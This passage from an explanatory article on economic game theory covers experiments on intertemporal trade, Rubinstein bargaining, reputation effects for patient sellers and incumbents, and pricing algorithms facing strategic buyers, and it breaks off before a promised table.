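Agranov and colleagues tested intertemporal trade with 204 participants at Princeton. Each session used one of four pairs of continuation probabilities, and the computer decided separately when each player's earnings would stop. Participants played ten games, each with a new randomly chosen partner. They chose in blocks of 12 rounds and learned only at the end of a block whether and when their earnings had stopped, so one player's exit didn't interrupt the game. Before each game, partners could chat freely about what to do.

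The table shows how pairs played in the last five games, counting only patterns that held for all 12 rounds of the first block.

| Continuation probabilities | Participants | Took turns | Traded over time | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 42 | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| 90% and 90% | 46 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| 40% and 30% | 56 | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| 90% and 30% | 60 | 1% | 93% | 6% |

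Two equally impatient players conflict over the first round. Each has a 70% chance of earning nothing afterward, so both want the payoff of 6 immediately. About 10% of their chats ended without an agreement, and they failed to match in the first round significantly more often than two players who each had a 90% chance of continuing.

A small difference in patience helped settle who should go first. With patience levels of 40% and 30%, more than 99% of chats ended in agreement. When partners planned simple turn-taking, they gave the first 6 to the less patient player 85% of the time, and they matched in the first round significantly more often than pairs at 30% and 30%. But among pairs that matched in round one, the unequal pairs later failed to match in an average of 0.68 rounds per block, compared with 0.32 for the equally impatient pairs, though few of those later rounds were likely to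 count.

The 40% and 30% pairs also earned less in total than they could have. If the less patient player takes the 6 only in round one, the normalised payoffs are 4.5 for that player and 3 for the other. Taking turns gives them about 4.85 and 2.43, which is a lower total and a less equal split. Pairs still took turns more often, perhaps because the difference in the total is small and taking turns is a familiar way to share.

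With continuation chances of 90% and 30%, the gain from trade was large. Partners planned a trade in 96% of chats, and no pair that agreed on one broke the agreement. In 69% of these plans, the impatient player got the 6 for three rounds instead of two. This raises the impatient player's normalised payoff from 5.55 to about 5.87 and lowers the patient player's from 5.05 to about 4.65. In the points that participants were earning, the patient player loses 4.05 on average from the extra round and the impatient one gains only 0.45, because an impatient player has only a 9% chance of still earning in round three. Fewer than 5% of participants in these sessions mentioned fairness when they described their choices.

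The experiment is good evidence that people can see the benefits of trading over time and agree on a schedule, but it only weakly tests whether they would keep to one. Participants could talk beforehand, and once both expected a schedule, neither could gain in any round by deviating alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the borrower would be tempted to default.

Some of the less patient pairs broke their agreements. In seven pairs at 30% and 30%, and seven more at 40% and 30%, one player departed from an agreed plan to take turns in the first two rounds. In 11 of these 14 pairs, the partner responded in the next round by insisting on its own preferred outcome, which would limit the other player's payoff to at most 1.

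### Who gains more when they have to bargain?

Any trade over time can follow different schedules, some better for one player and some better for the other. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed how two people with different discount factors would divide a fixed sum. Player 1 proposes a split, and player 2 accepts or rejects it. If player 2 rejects it, player 2 makes the next proposal one round later. They alternate until someone accepts, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a player's share by that player's discount factor.

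Let x be the share that player 1 gets when it proposes, and y the share that player 2 gets when it proposes. Player 2 can reject an offer and get y one round later, which is worth δ₂y today. Player 1 therefore offers exactly δ₂y and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δ₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect outcome, with agreement on the first offer.

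If player 1 has a discount factor of 0.9, player 2 has one of 0.4, and player 1 proposes first, player 1 gets 0.6/0.64, or about 94%, of the sum. If player 2 proposes first, player 2 gets 0.1/0.64, or about 16%, and player 1 still gets 84%. Two players with discount factors of 0.9 would split the sum about 53 to 47 in favour of the first proposer. When both players are very patient, who proposes first hardly matters. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the more patient player gets about two thirds either way.

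In a second version of the model, each round of delay reduces a player's share by a fixed amount instead of by a fraction. If player 1 loses less per round than player 2, it gets everything. If player 1 loses more, it gets only an amount equal to player 2's loss per round, even though it makes the first offer.

The patient side gains more in Rubinstein's bargaining model, while in the prisoner's dilemma an impatient player with a discount factor of 0.4 could extract a tribute from a patient one at 0.9. In both games the advantage goes to the player that loses less by refusing. Refusing an offer in Rubinstein's model means waiting, which reduces the value of the next round's payoff by 60% for the impatient player and only 10% for the patient one. In the prisoner's dilemma, refusing means defecting now and losing cooperation later. Only the impatient player prefers that to ordinary cooperation,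 so it can more easily threaten to defect.

Many real negotiations combine bargaining with repeated interaction. A union and an employer keep dealing with each other while they negotiate, and either can make the wait more expensive by striking or locking workers out. *Perfect equilibria in a negotiation model* covers such cases by having the players play a stage game in every round that ends without agreement. If the players are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, including some in which fully rational players who know everything about each other delay agreement even though the delay hurts them both. Rubinstein's unique split therefore depends partly on the assumption that nothing happens while the players wait.

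People also use less of their bargaining power than the formula predicts. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) had participants bargain in a single session, but each rejected offer delayed their payment, by a week for some and by a month for others. Both partners knew about the delays. Those with the shorter delay had less to lose by holding out and got better terms, but their average advantage was less than 3.5% of the sum. About half of all opening proposals were equal splits. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which also gave players unequal discount factors, found that fairness and learning affected the outcome alongside rational calculation, and that players tended to refuse inequitable offers.

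Kim and colleagues then postponed every payment by a further week, including payments for immediate agreement. With a constant discount factor this should change nothing, since it reduces the value of every agreement by the same proportion. But the advantage of the shorter delay was no longer statistically significant. In another version, where each rejection delayed both sides' payments by a week, bargainers whose payments all came a week later did better than those who could be paid at once. Both results suggest that people put extra weight on being paid today, which a constant discount factor can't describe, and that their partners take advantage of it.

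## When can a patient player exploit short-sighted opponents?

In bargaining, patience helps because the patient side loses less by waiting. Patience also helps a player who faces a series of different opponents, but for another reason. If tourists read reviews, each meal a restaurant serves affects how later diners behave, and only the restaurant cares about that. Game theorists call the resulting advantage a reputation effect.

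A patient player gains nothing from a reputation against myopic opponents in the prisoner's dilemma, because they always defect. Reputation matters in games where a short-sighted player's best choice depends on what it expects the patient player to do.

### A seller and a line of buyers

Suppose a seller meets a new buyer in every round. The seller chooses high or low quality, and the buyer, who can't judge quality in advance, chooses between an expensive version of the product and a cheap one. The payoffs, with the seller's first, come from the example in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003).

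| | Buyer takes expensive version | Buyer takes cheap version |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low quality** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The seller always earns 1 more from low quality than from high quality, so in a single round it chooses low quality, the buyer takes the cheap version, and each gets 1. If the buyer thinks the chance of high quality is p, the expensive version is worth 3p to the buyer and the cheap one 1 + p, so the buyer takes the expensive version when p is at least 1/2. If the seller could publicly commit to high quality, every buyer would take the expensive version and the seller would get 2, its Stackelberg payoff.

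When buyers see all past rounds and know that the seller maximises its own payoff, a patient seller can earn anything between 1 and 2. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, suppose instead that buyers see a small chance that the seller is a commitment type, which here means one that delivers high quality in every round regardless of its payoff. Otherwise it is a normal seller, who maximises its payoff. Only the seller knows its type.

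### At most six refusals

Suppose buyers initially believe there is a 1% chance that the seller is committed, and a normal seller imitates the committed one. Some buyers may refuse to trust the seller. A buyer who refuses must believe the overall chance of high quality is below 1/2, given that a committed seller always delivers it and a normal seller may or may not.

After that round, everyone sees that the quality was high. By Bayes' rule, the new belief that the seller is committed equals the old belief divided by the chance the buyer had given to high quality. If that chance was 20%, for example, the belief rises from 1% to 5%. A buyer refuses only when that chance is below 1/2, so each refusal more than doubles the belief. Six refusals raise it from 1% to above 64%, and the next buyer trusts the seller because the committed type alone makes high quality more likely than not. The seller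 therefore faces at most six refusals, however long the game lasts.

Buyers who already expect a normal seller to deliver high quality learn little about whether the seller is committed when it does so. They might still think the chance of commitment is 1%, but they trust the seller anyway. As Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a normal seller imitating a committed one needs to convince buyers only that it will deliver high quality, not that it is committed to doing so.

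In the worst case for the seller, all six refusals come at the start. The seller then gets 0 for six rounds and 2 in every later round, for a normalised payoff of 2δ⁶. In general, the seller is guaranteed at least a fraction δ⁶ of the gap between its worst payoff and its Stackelberg payoff, on top of its worst payoff. At δ = 0.99 this fraction is about 0.94, which gives a payoff of 1.88. At δ = 0.9 it is about 0.53, which gives a payoff of 1.06, only slightly more than the 1 the seller could get from low quality in every round.

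A normal seller gets this payoff by imitating the committed type. It may prefer another strategy, but in a Nash equilibrium its strategy must give it at least this payoff.

*Reputation* (Manea, 2016) gives a compact proof that buyers refuse at most ln μ / ln π times, where μ is their initial belief that the seller is committed and π is the minimum probability of high quality at which they will buy. This limit doesn't depend on the seller's discount factor, so the seller's loss from refusals approaches zero as the seller becomes more patient. The limit also grows slowly as the initial belief gets smaller. If that belief is one in a million, buyers refuse at most 19 times, and a seller with δ = 0.99 still secures about 83% of the Stackelberg payoff.

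### Honest sellers and predatory incumbents

The same mathematics can favour an aggressive player. In the chain-store game, an incumbent has shops in many towns and faces one possible entrant in each. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets, say, 2. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it, leaving the incumbent with 0 and the entrant with 1, or start a price war, leaving each with −1. The entrant stays out if it thinks the chance of a price war is at least 1/2. If entrants initially see a 1% chance that the incumbent always fights, there can be at most six price wars.

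If the last town is known and everyone knows that the incumbent is normal, backward induction implies that the incumbent accommodates every entrant, since fighting in the last town can't deter anybody. The small doubt about whether the incumbent is normal reverses this. The last entrant stays out only if it believes with probability at least 1/2 that the incumbent always fights. One town earlier the threshold is 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. With seven towns left it is 1/128, which is less than 1%, so in a chain of 100 towns the first 94 entrants stay out. The economists Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts established this kind of result in 1982, before the general theorem.

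The table compares what each side gets per round with and without the reputation, where "without" means repeating the equilibrium of the one-round game.

| Reputation | Patient player without it | Patient player with it | Opponent without it | Opponent with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always high quality | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| High quality slightly more than half the time | 1 | about 2.5 | 1 | about 1.5 |
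| Always fights entrants | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

An honest seller's reputation gives buyers a reason they wouldn't otherwise have to expect good products from a stranger. The incumbent's reputation deprives entrants of the payoff they would have got from accommodation. The seller in the middle row exploits its buyers, who get half of what they would get from consistently honest trade, but still more than they would get if the seller had no reputation. This seller can secure its payoff if buyers think it might be a type that mixes high and low quality in those proportions.

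The order of moves also matters. In the seller's game, the seller chooses quality before learning whether the buyer trusts it, so good quality leaves evidence even when the buyer refuses. If the buyer decides first, an untrusted seller has no chance to show that it is honest, and buyers can go on refusing forever. Levine and Fudenberg's result needs modifying in such games. The chain-store incumbent doesn't have this problem. An entrant who doubts that the incumbent will fight enters and gives it the chance to fight, so doubt can protect entrants from a bluff for only a few rounds.

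In some games, a concern for reputation hurts everyone. *Essays on reputation and repeated games* studies one of these, Ely and Välimäki's game about a car mechanic. A good mechanic avoids recommending an expensive repair, even when the car needs it, because bad mechanics always recommend it. Customers foresee this and stay away.

### What the guarantee leaves open for buyers

Levine and Fudenberg's theorem sets a lower bound on the seller's payoff but doesn't directly restrict its behaviour. Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, calculate the minimum frequency with which a patient seller might deliver high quality. In the game above, that minimum is one third of rounds, weighted by the seller's discounting. At that minimum, buyers trust the seller in two thirds of rounds, and it delivers high quality in half of those. In the remaining third, it delivers low quality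 to buyers who take the cheap version. The seller averages 2, the same as if it always delivered high quality, while buyers average about 1.33 instead of 3. In another equilibrium, the seller delivers high quality in every round, and reputation alone doesn't determine which of the two occurs.

Li and Pei find that subsidising the cheap version can raise the minimum frequency of high quality. With a subsidy of 0.5, buyers demand a 3/4 chance of high quality instead of 1/2, and the minimum frequency rises from one third to 60%. In the entry game, a small subsidy to entrants makes the incumbent fight more often, but a large enough subsidy removes its reason to fight.

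### Sellers who are all tempted to cheat

Sellers that never cheat, whatever it costs them, may be implausible. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) leaves them out, so every possible seller gains by betraying a buyer, and sellers differ only in how much they gain. The buyer moves first and chooses whether to trust the seller. Without trust, both get 0. Suppose a buyer who trusts gains 1 if the seller makes an effort and loses 1 if not, so the buyer trusts when the chance of effort is at least 1/2. A trusted seller gets 1 by betraying the buyer, or 1 minus its cost of effort by making the effort. Only the seller knows whether that cost is 0.2, 0.6 or 0.8.

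If buyers knew that the cost was 0.6, a patient seller could get at most 0.4. If they don't know, it can get up to about 0.62. For a seller with cost θ, when the lowest cost that buyers consider possible is θ₁, the best payoff in this example is

(1 − θ/2) · (1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₁/2).

The first factor, 0.7 here, is what the seller could get by publicly committing to make an effort half the time. The rest, about 0.89, is there because even the lowest-cost seller is tempted to skip the effort. The result doesn't depend on how likely buyers think each cost is. As the lowest possible cost approaches 0, every seller can get close to what public commitment would give it.

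A seller with a cost of 0.6 does best in equilibria where it honours its buyers' trust in about 44% of rounds, betrays it in another 44%, and goes untrusted in 11%. Its buyers lose as often as they gain, so on average they get 0, the same as if they had never trusted it.

Buyers trust this seller because they don't know its cost, and effort is likely enough on average across the possible sellers. The lowest-cost seller also betrays buyers sometimes, so one betrayal doesn't reveal that a seller has a higher cost, and a period of effort can restore its reputation. Buyers still learn something from each betrayal. Eventually they stop learning, and the seller gains nothing more from its private information. This happens in the seller's best equilibria, but the game also has equilibria in which no buyer trusts it.

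### Opponents who look ahead a little

Opponents with some patience can be easier to exploit than those with none. Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues study a very patient player facing a long-lived opponent who has some patience, but less, in *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets -1. The patient player would get 0 against a myopic opponent.

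If the opponent is also fairly patient, the patient player can build a reputation for a strategy that includes threats. For example, it might cooperate in every other round as long as the opponent always cooperates, and punish any defection. The opponent then alternates between 1 and −1, averaging about 0, which is all it could get by resisting. The patient player averages about 3/2. Celentani and colleagues prove that a sufficiently patient player gets close to this average in every Nash equilibrium. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, the patient player's average would be about 4.33, the ceiling that Dasgupta and Ghosh found.

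The result requires some noise. In the example, each player occasionally intends one action but plays the other. Without noise, an opponent that always complies never sees a punishment, so it never learns how the patient player would respond to rebellion. It might even suspect that complying will bring punishment. The less noise there is, the more patient the patient player must be.

Celentani and colleagues also show that, without noise, a patient player can earn less than it would by committing to its best action. In their example, both players would get 2 under that commitment, but there is an equilibrium in which the patient player takes the action in every round and still averages only 1. Half the time, the opponent chooses the reply that is worse for both of them, because it would be treated badly later if it departed from this pattern. This can happen even when the opponent's discount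 factor is 0.99 and the patient player's is arbitrarily close to 1.

When opponents can see everything, hostile reputations again hold up better than generous ones. Wolitzky reports Klaus Schmidt's result that a much more patient player can secure the payoff from committing to an action that holds the opponent to its minmax payoff. The opponent then has nothing worse to fear, so it responds in its own interest. Fighting entrants is such an action, since staying out gives an entrant its minmax payoff of 0. Providing high quality is not, because it gives a buyer 3, which a long-lived buyer might worry about losing. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* finds that the guarantee against a long-lived opponent is generally lower than Levine and Fudenberg's, and that adding finitely complicated commitment types doesn't raise it.

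### Opponents who are just as patient

Reputation can fail between equally patient players even when both want the same thing. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Cripps and Thomas, in which two players each get 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and each has some chance of being committed to B. If that chance is small enough and both players are patient enough, there are equilibria in which both get almost nothing, even though it seems that either could establish B by playing it repeatedly.

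A myopic opponent switches to B as soon as it thinks B is likely in the current round. A patient opponent also considers how switching will affect its future, and the more patient it is, the more certain it needs to be before switching. When both players are more patient, each is therefore willing to spend longer persuading the other, but is also harder to persuade.

According to *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2009), when equally patient players choose simultaneously and observe each other perfectly, reputation guarantees survive only in special games. These include games where the reputation-builder's best outcome leaves the other player with its minmax payoff, and games where the action the reputation-builder wants to be known for is already its best choice whatever the opponent does. The paper proves that a patient player can secure its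 best feasible payoff in a wider class of games if it sees its opponent's actions imperfectly. As with Celentani and colleagues, the observation errors ensure that players see both a strategy's rewards and its punishments. *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* finds that the advantage can also shrink when there are several long-lived opponents.

### Reputations that fade

Suppose that buyers see only reviews, and that high quality earns a good review 80% of the time and low quality 40%. Levine and Fudenberg later extended their guarantee to cases like this, where buyers observe quality imperfectly, so a patient enough seller still gets close to 2 when there is some chance that it is committed. If buyers knew the seller was normal, it could get at most 1.5, because buyers would have to punish bad reviews and even an honest seller would get some.

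Cripps and colleagues prove that, with imperfect observation like this, a normal seller's reputation eventually disappears. Suppose buyers think the seller is equally likely to be committed or normal, and expect a normal seller to deliver high quality 95% of the time. A bad review then lowers their belief in commitment only from 50% to about 48%. Because a bad review hurts its reputation so little, the seller sometimes cuts quality. These lapses may be rare, but they never stop, and buyers eventually learn that the seller is normal.

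Both results can hold because they concern different periods. The seller's payoff depends mostly on the rounds within its effective horizon, while its reputation may fade long after that. Buyers who arrive later get a worse deal, and in some equilibria quality very probably ends up permanently low.

A reputation can last if outside events keep renewing buyers' doubts about the seller. Wolitzky describes a model in which the seller's type has a small chance of being redrawn each round, as when a restaurant changes hands without announcing it. Past evidence then never makes buyers certain of the seller's type, so the seller always has a reason to keep proving itself. Even a very small chance of replacement restores much of the guarantee for a patient seller.

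### Buyers with short memories

Reputation can survive when buyers remember very little. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022), each buyer sees only how often the seller made an effort in the last K rounds, not the order, and doesn't know how long the game has lasted. Pei assumes that shirking saves the seller less when buyers trust it than when they don't, and shows that a patient seller can then secure its commitment payoff even if K is 1. Under this assumption, a seller that found it worthwhile to rebuild a lost reputation would not have found it worthwhile to lose it in the first place, so a clean record is strong evidence that the next product will be good.

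Longer memories can be worse for buyers. Suppose buyers remember the last K rounds, expect the seller to shirk once every K rounds, and buy only when they think the chance of effort is at least 80%. If K is ten, a buyer who sees one lapse puts the chance of another at about 10% and still buys, so the seller can shirk once every ten rounds without punishment. If K is three, the buyer puts the chance at about a third and refuses, which gives the seller a reason not to shirk. Pei shows that buyers can count on nearly their best possible outcome only if K is below a certain cutoff.

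### When the relationship may end early

A seller needs to survive long enough to benefit from its reputation. If each refusal carries a 10% risk of bankruptcy, the chance of surviving six refusals is about 53%. If the risk is 50%, the chance is under 2%. The seller's patience does not change these figures.

Luo (2025), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies games in which the players' actions affect whether the game continues. In the chain-store game, for example, a successful entrant might displace the incumbent. Luo shows that in such games reputation can be useless even to an extremely patient player whose every action is visible, and that the player's equilibrium payoff can be close to the worst possible.

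Luo proves that the long-run player is again guaranteed its Stackelberg payoff under two conditions. First, the game must be likely enough to continue that the threat of losing future trade can keep a normal long-run player to the committed action. Second, the short-sighted players must behave the same way whenever they hold the same beliefs about the long-run player's type, which rules out equilibria where their behaviour changes for reasons unrelated to the long-run player's reputation.

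### Buyers who misread the evidence

In Jehiel and Samuelson (2011), buyers know how each type of seller behaves on average but miss how that behaviour changes with the seller's record. A patient seller may then be able to secure more than its Stackelberg payoff.

Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, argues that a different mistake, however small, can completely remove the benefit of reputation. Suppose high quality earns a good review 80% of the time, but buyers think a committed seller would earn 81%, a rate no seller can sustain. Over a long run of reviews, a normal seller delivering high quality fits the record better than a committed one, so buyers eventually stop believing the seller is committed. By Vong's theorem, a very patient seller then gets no more than it would if buyers knew it was normal, which is 1.5 here instead of 2.

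Vong also shows that some errors are harmless. Suppose buyers expect a committed seller to deliver high quality only 60% of the time, and make the same mistake about the reviews that high quality earns. They then expect 64.6% of its reviews to be good, when the true figure would be 64%. A seller can match that expectation by delivering high quality 61.5% of the time, and its reputation works as before.

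The theorem is hard to reconcile with the counting argument. In the 81% example, buyers' belief that the seller is committed falls very slowly, and only while they expect high quality and therefore trust the seller. Buyers who refuse expect at most 60% good reviews, so an honest seller's 80% raises the belief more than 250 times as fast as it falls. In the long run, a seller that always delivers high quality would be refused in fewer than 0.4% of rounds and earn about 1.99. The seller's equilibrium payoff can't be lower than that, so it can't be 1.5.

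The problem seems to be a step in the proof that ignores buyers' mistakes when the discounted average of those mistakes is close to zero. Mistakes in the remote future barely affect that average, but the prospect of them can still give a seller a reason to be honest now. Unless the proof can be repaired or the theorem narrowed, this threat to reputation remains unproven.

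## What happens when a seller learns from a buyer who plans ahead?

When a seller learns from a buyer's choices, a patient buyer can profit by refusing good prices now to get lower ones later, just as a patient seller can profit from what buyers learn about it.

Online advertising has many such buyers. When someone opens a web page, an ad exchange auctions its ad space to advertisers' computers. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, point out that many of these auctions have only one bidder, so the publisher's minimum price works as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The same buyer may face thousands of these offers a day. Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in repeated auctions*, contrast this with eBay, where each buyer enters only a few of the site's many auctions and so has little reason to think about later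 ones.

### Regret

Suppose a seller offers an item in each of T rounds at a price between 0 and 1. The item is worth v to the buyer in every round, but the seller doesn't know v and sees only whether the buyer accepts.

Computer scientists usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is what the best single action in hindsight would have earned over all the rounds, minus what the algorithm earned. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

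A no-regret seller does well against a truthful buyer, who accepts any price up to their value v. If v is 0.8, prices end up near 0.8. If the buyer instead refuses every price above 0.1, the seller learns that higher prices earn nothing, and prices settle near 0.1. The seller still has almost no regret, because 0.1 was the best fixed price given those refusals.

Amin and colleagues therefore use strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. In this example, strategic regret is about 0.7 per round. From here on, "regret" for sellers means strategic regret.

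In this model, the seller doesn't discount future revenue and announces its pricing algorithm in advance. The buyer then chooses the responses that maximise its own discounted gains.

### How much a patient buyer costs the seller

Amin and colleagues prove that for any pricing algorithm, the seller's regret is at least H/12 for some buyer value. Here H is the sum of the buyer's discount weights, 1 + δ + δ² + …, over the T rounds. In a long game, H is close to the buyer's effective horizon.

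Over 10,000 rounds, a buyer with δ = 0.99 has an H of 100, so the lower bound on the seller's regret is only about 8. For a buyer who doesn't discount, H is 10,000 and the regret is at least 833.

The proof turns the repeated game into a single sale. For any pricing algorithm, a buyer with each possible value has a best response in the repeated game. In the single sale, the buyer states a value, and the seller picks a round at random, in proportion to the buyer's discount weights. The buyer then gets the outcome that a buyer with the stated value would have had in that round by playing their best response. Stating the true value is the buyer's best choice, since their best response in the repeated game is already at least as good for them as imitating a buyer with any other value.

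No such honest sale can capture the full value of every buyer. Consider buyers with values of 1/4 and 1/2. To earn more than two thirds of the first buyer's value, the seller has to sell to that buyer more than two thirds of the time, at an average price of at most 1/4. The second buyer could then gain more than 1/6 on average by pretending to be the first, so the seller has to leave the second buyer at least that much. The seller therefore loses at least a third of one buyer's value, which is 1/12 for the first buyer or 1/6 for the second.

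The regret in the repeated game is at least H times this loss. The seller can't recover it in the rounds that the buyer discounts, because a buyer who can walk away will leave if it would pay more in the remaining rounds than it would gain from them.

A short calculation raises the constant from 1/12 to 1/e, or about 0.37. Suppose the chance that the buyer's value is at least p equals 1/(e·p) for every p from 1/e to 1. Every price in that range then earns 1/e per round on average, and no other way of selling in a single round earns more. The buyer's average value is 2/e, so the average loss is at least 1/e per round. Against a buyer who doesn't discount, the regret over 10,000 rounds is therefore at least about 3,680 for some buyer value.

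A seller can match that figure without learning anything. Each round, it draws a price between 1/e and 1 with density 1/p, so lower prices are more likely, and it ignores the buyer's past answers. Since refusals don't affect later prices, the buyer has no reason to lie, and the seller's regret is at most T/e. Learning therefore can't improve the seller's worst case when the buyer doesn't discount.

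### Pricing for impatient buyers

A simple algorithm can work against impatient buyers. Amin and colleagues' Monotone algorithm starts at a price of 1, cuts it by a fixed percentage after each refusal and keeps it the same after each acceptance. For 10,000 rounds, they set the cut at about 1%.

A buyer with a value of 0.5 and δ = 0.9 refuses 79 offers and then buys in every remaining round at about 0.456, so the seller earns about 4,520 of a possible 5,000. A buyer with δ = 0.99 finds it worth refusing 139 offers, 69 of them at prices below its value, and then pays about 0.25, so the seller earns about 2,470.

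Smaller cuts make waiting less attractive. With cuts of 0.1%, the buyer with δ = 0.99 ends up paying about 0.455, and the seller earns about 4,190 despite 788 refusals. The guarantee for Monotone is useful only when H is well below the square root of T, which is 100 here.

Their Phased algorithm handles buyers whose value changes at random from round to round. It works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. In the first part of a phase, the seller tries each price on a fixed list many times, whatever the buyer does. For the rest of the phase, it charges the price that earned the most in the trials. The buyer has no reason to lie in these later rounds, because its answers there don't affect later prices. Lying during the trials can bring lower prices, but the buyer must first give up gains over many rounds. If H grows like T^c with c below 1, the regret grows roughly like T^√c, so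 the algorithm is no-regret.

### Reacting slowly

The same principle applies outside pricing. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) study leader-follower games, in which a leader acts first and a follower sees the action and responds. The leader wants to learn the follower's preferences, but the follower may disguise them. For example, an attacker might attack a less preferred target for a while so that the defender moves its guards away from the one the attacker most wants to hit.

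If the seller waits D rounds before using any response, a misleading response can affect only payoffs at least D rounds away. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a buyer whose discount factor is δ, those payoffs are worth at most δᴰ/(1 − δ) to the buyer. A long enough delay therefore makes the buyer respond almost as a myopic player would. To keep the payoff the buyer gives up to mislead the seller below 0.01 in any round, Haghtalab and colleagues' formula gives a delay of 70 rounds at δ = 0.9 and 922 at δ = 0.99. No finite delay works for a buyer who doesn't discount and expects to play forever.

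Waiting also slows the leader's learning. The simplest method runs D copies of a learning algorithm in turn, which can multiply the regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues get much less regret in several games by collecting responses in batches and choosing varied actions within each batch. The learning algorithm must also tolerate small errors, because the follower's responses are only nearly honest. In their security game, the number of rounds needed to find a good defence grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, whereas with the best earlier method it grew roughly with the cube of the number of targets. If the leader doesn't know δ, it can run several copies with increasing guesses at the right delay, but this increases the regret.

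### Offering a menu

A seller who has to learn from refusals inevitably loses some revenue, because a refused price earns nothing. In *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, Zuo (2026) reduces this loss by letting the buyer choose between two options. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's value is between 0.5 and 1, and offers the whole item for 0.625 or half of it for 0.25. A myopic buyer picks the whole item if its value is above 0.75 and the half otherwise, so the choice reveals whether its value is above 0.75. A myopic buyer with a value of 0.7 would refuse a posted price of 0.75, but it pays 0.25 for the half.

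A patient buyer might choose the half to make the seller think its value is low. Zuo's seller therefore offers the same menu for a whole phase and stops selling for good if the buyer switches options. A buyer who wants to mislead the seller has to take the worse option in every round of the phase. The phases are long enough that the buyer loses more this way than it gains later, after discounting, unless its value is so close to the midpoint that either classification is acceptable.

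With this method, the seller's regret is at most a constant times H, no matter how many rounds there are, and Zuo shows that no menu can improve on that bound by more than a constant factor. With posted prices, regret must grow with the number of rounds, though extremely slowly.

Pricing is harder when each item has its own features, such as the page an ad appears on. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025) rules out a computationally efficient no-regret algorithm for its version of this problem. It instead studies algorithms whose average revenue stays within a small margin of the best fixed pricing policy's.

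### When the seller discounts too

Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, study which algorithm earns the seller the most on average when the seller knows how likely each buyer value is and both sides discount future payoffs. The natural benchmark is the Myerson price, which maximises the price times the chance that the buyer's value is at least that high. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the Myerson price is 0.5 and earns an average of 0.25 per round.

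When the seller and buyer are equally patient, charging the Myerson price in every round is optimal, so the seller gains nothing by adjusting prices to the buyer's answers. The seller earns the same from a "big deal", in which the buyer either pays for every round in advance or faces prices it will always refuse.

When the seller is less patient than the buyer, the big deal earns more than a constant price because the seller gets its money at once. Suppose the seller's discount factor is 0.8 and the buyer's is 0.9. A constant price of 0.5 gives the seller an expected discounted total of 0.25·5 = 1.25. But the buyer's discount weights add up to 10, so a buyer who values the good at more than 0.5 per round will pay 5 up front. Half of all buyers accept, so the seller expects 2.5, the same as a seller as patient as the buyer would. In general, the big deal multiplies the seller's revenue by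 (1 − δ_S)/(1 − δ_B), where δ_S is the seller's discount factor and δ_B the buyer's.

When the buyer is less patient than the seller, the seller can profit from learning, but the best algorithm generally has no simple formula. A game of T rounds can need 2ᵀ − 1 different prices, one for each possible history of acceptances and refusals. Vanunts and Drutsa find these prices numerically.

In a two-round game where the seller's discount factor is 0.8 and the buyer's is 0.2, their equations give a first price of about 0.518. The second price is 0.563 if the buyer accepts the first and 0.336 if it refuses. A buyer with a value of 0.55 would gain 0.032 by accepting the first price, but it refuses because waiting for the lower price gains it 0.2·(0.55 − 0.336), or about 0.043. The seller accounts for such refusals when setting its prices and expects discounted revenue of about 0.484, compared with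 0.45 from a constant price.

The advantage disappears as the two discount factors approach each other. With three rounds, the best algorithm sometimes raises the price after a refusal. When the seller's discount factor is 0.8, this happens once the buyer's is above about 0.54.

In theory, the seller could earn far more by lending to the buyer than by pricing cleverly. Zuo notes that a seller who doesn't discount could pay the buyer 1 in the first round and collect 1/δ^(T−1) in the last. With δ = 0.99 and 1,000 rounds, the repayment would be about 23,000. The buyer would default, as in the earlier loans between unequally patient players, and Zuo excludes such contracts by letting the buyer leave at any time.

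### When the buyer is the one learning

Advertisers often can't plan against a seller's algorithm because they don't know what it is. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) notes that search engines rarely publish how they set minimum prices. In the paper's model, the seller plans ahead and the buyer bids using a no-regret algorithm.

Many standard algorithms of this kind are mean-based, meaning they almost never choose an action whose total past reward is well below that of the best action. A buyer that runs one is a naive learner because it ignores how its bids affect later prices.

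In Braverman and colleagues' example, the buyer's value changes at random from round to round, and the buyer keeps a separate tally of past rewards for each value. The seller accepts only bids of 0, which never win, and bids of 1, which always win. A bid of 1 costs the buyer nothing in the first half of the game and 1 in the second half. The table shows the results over 12,000 rounds.

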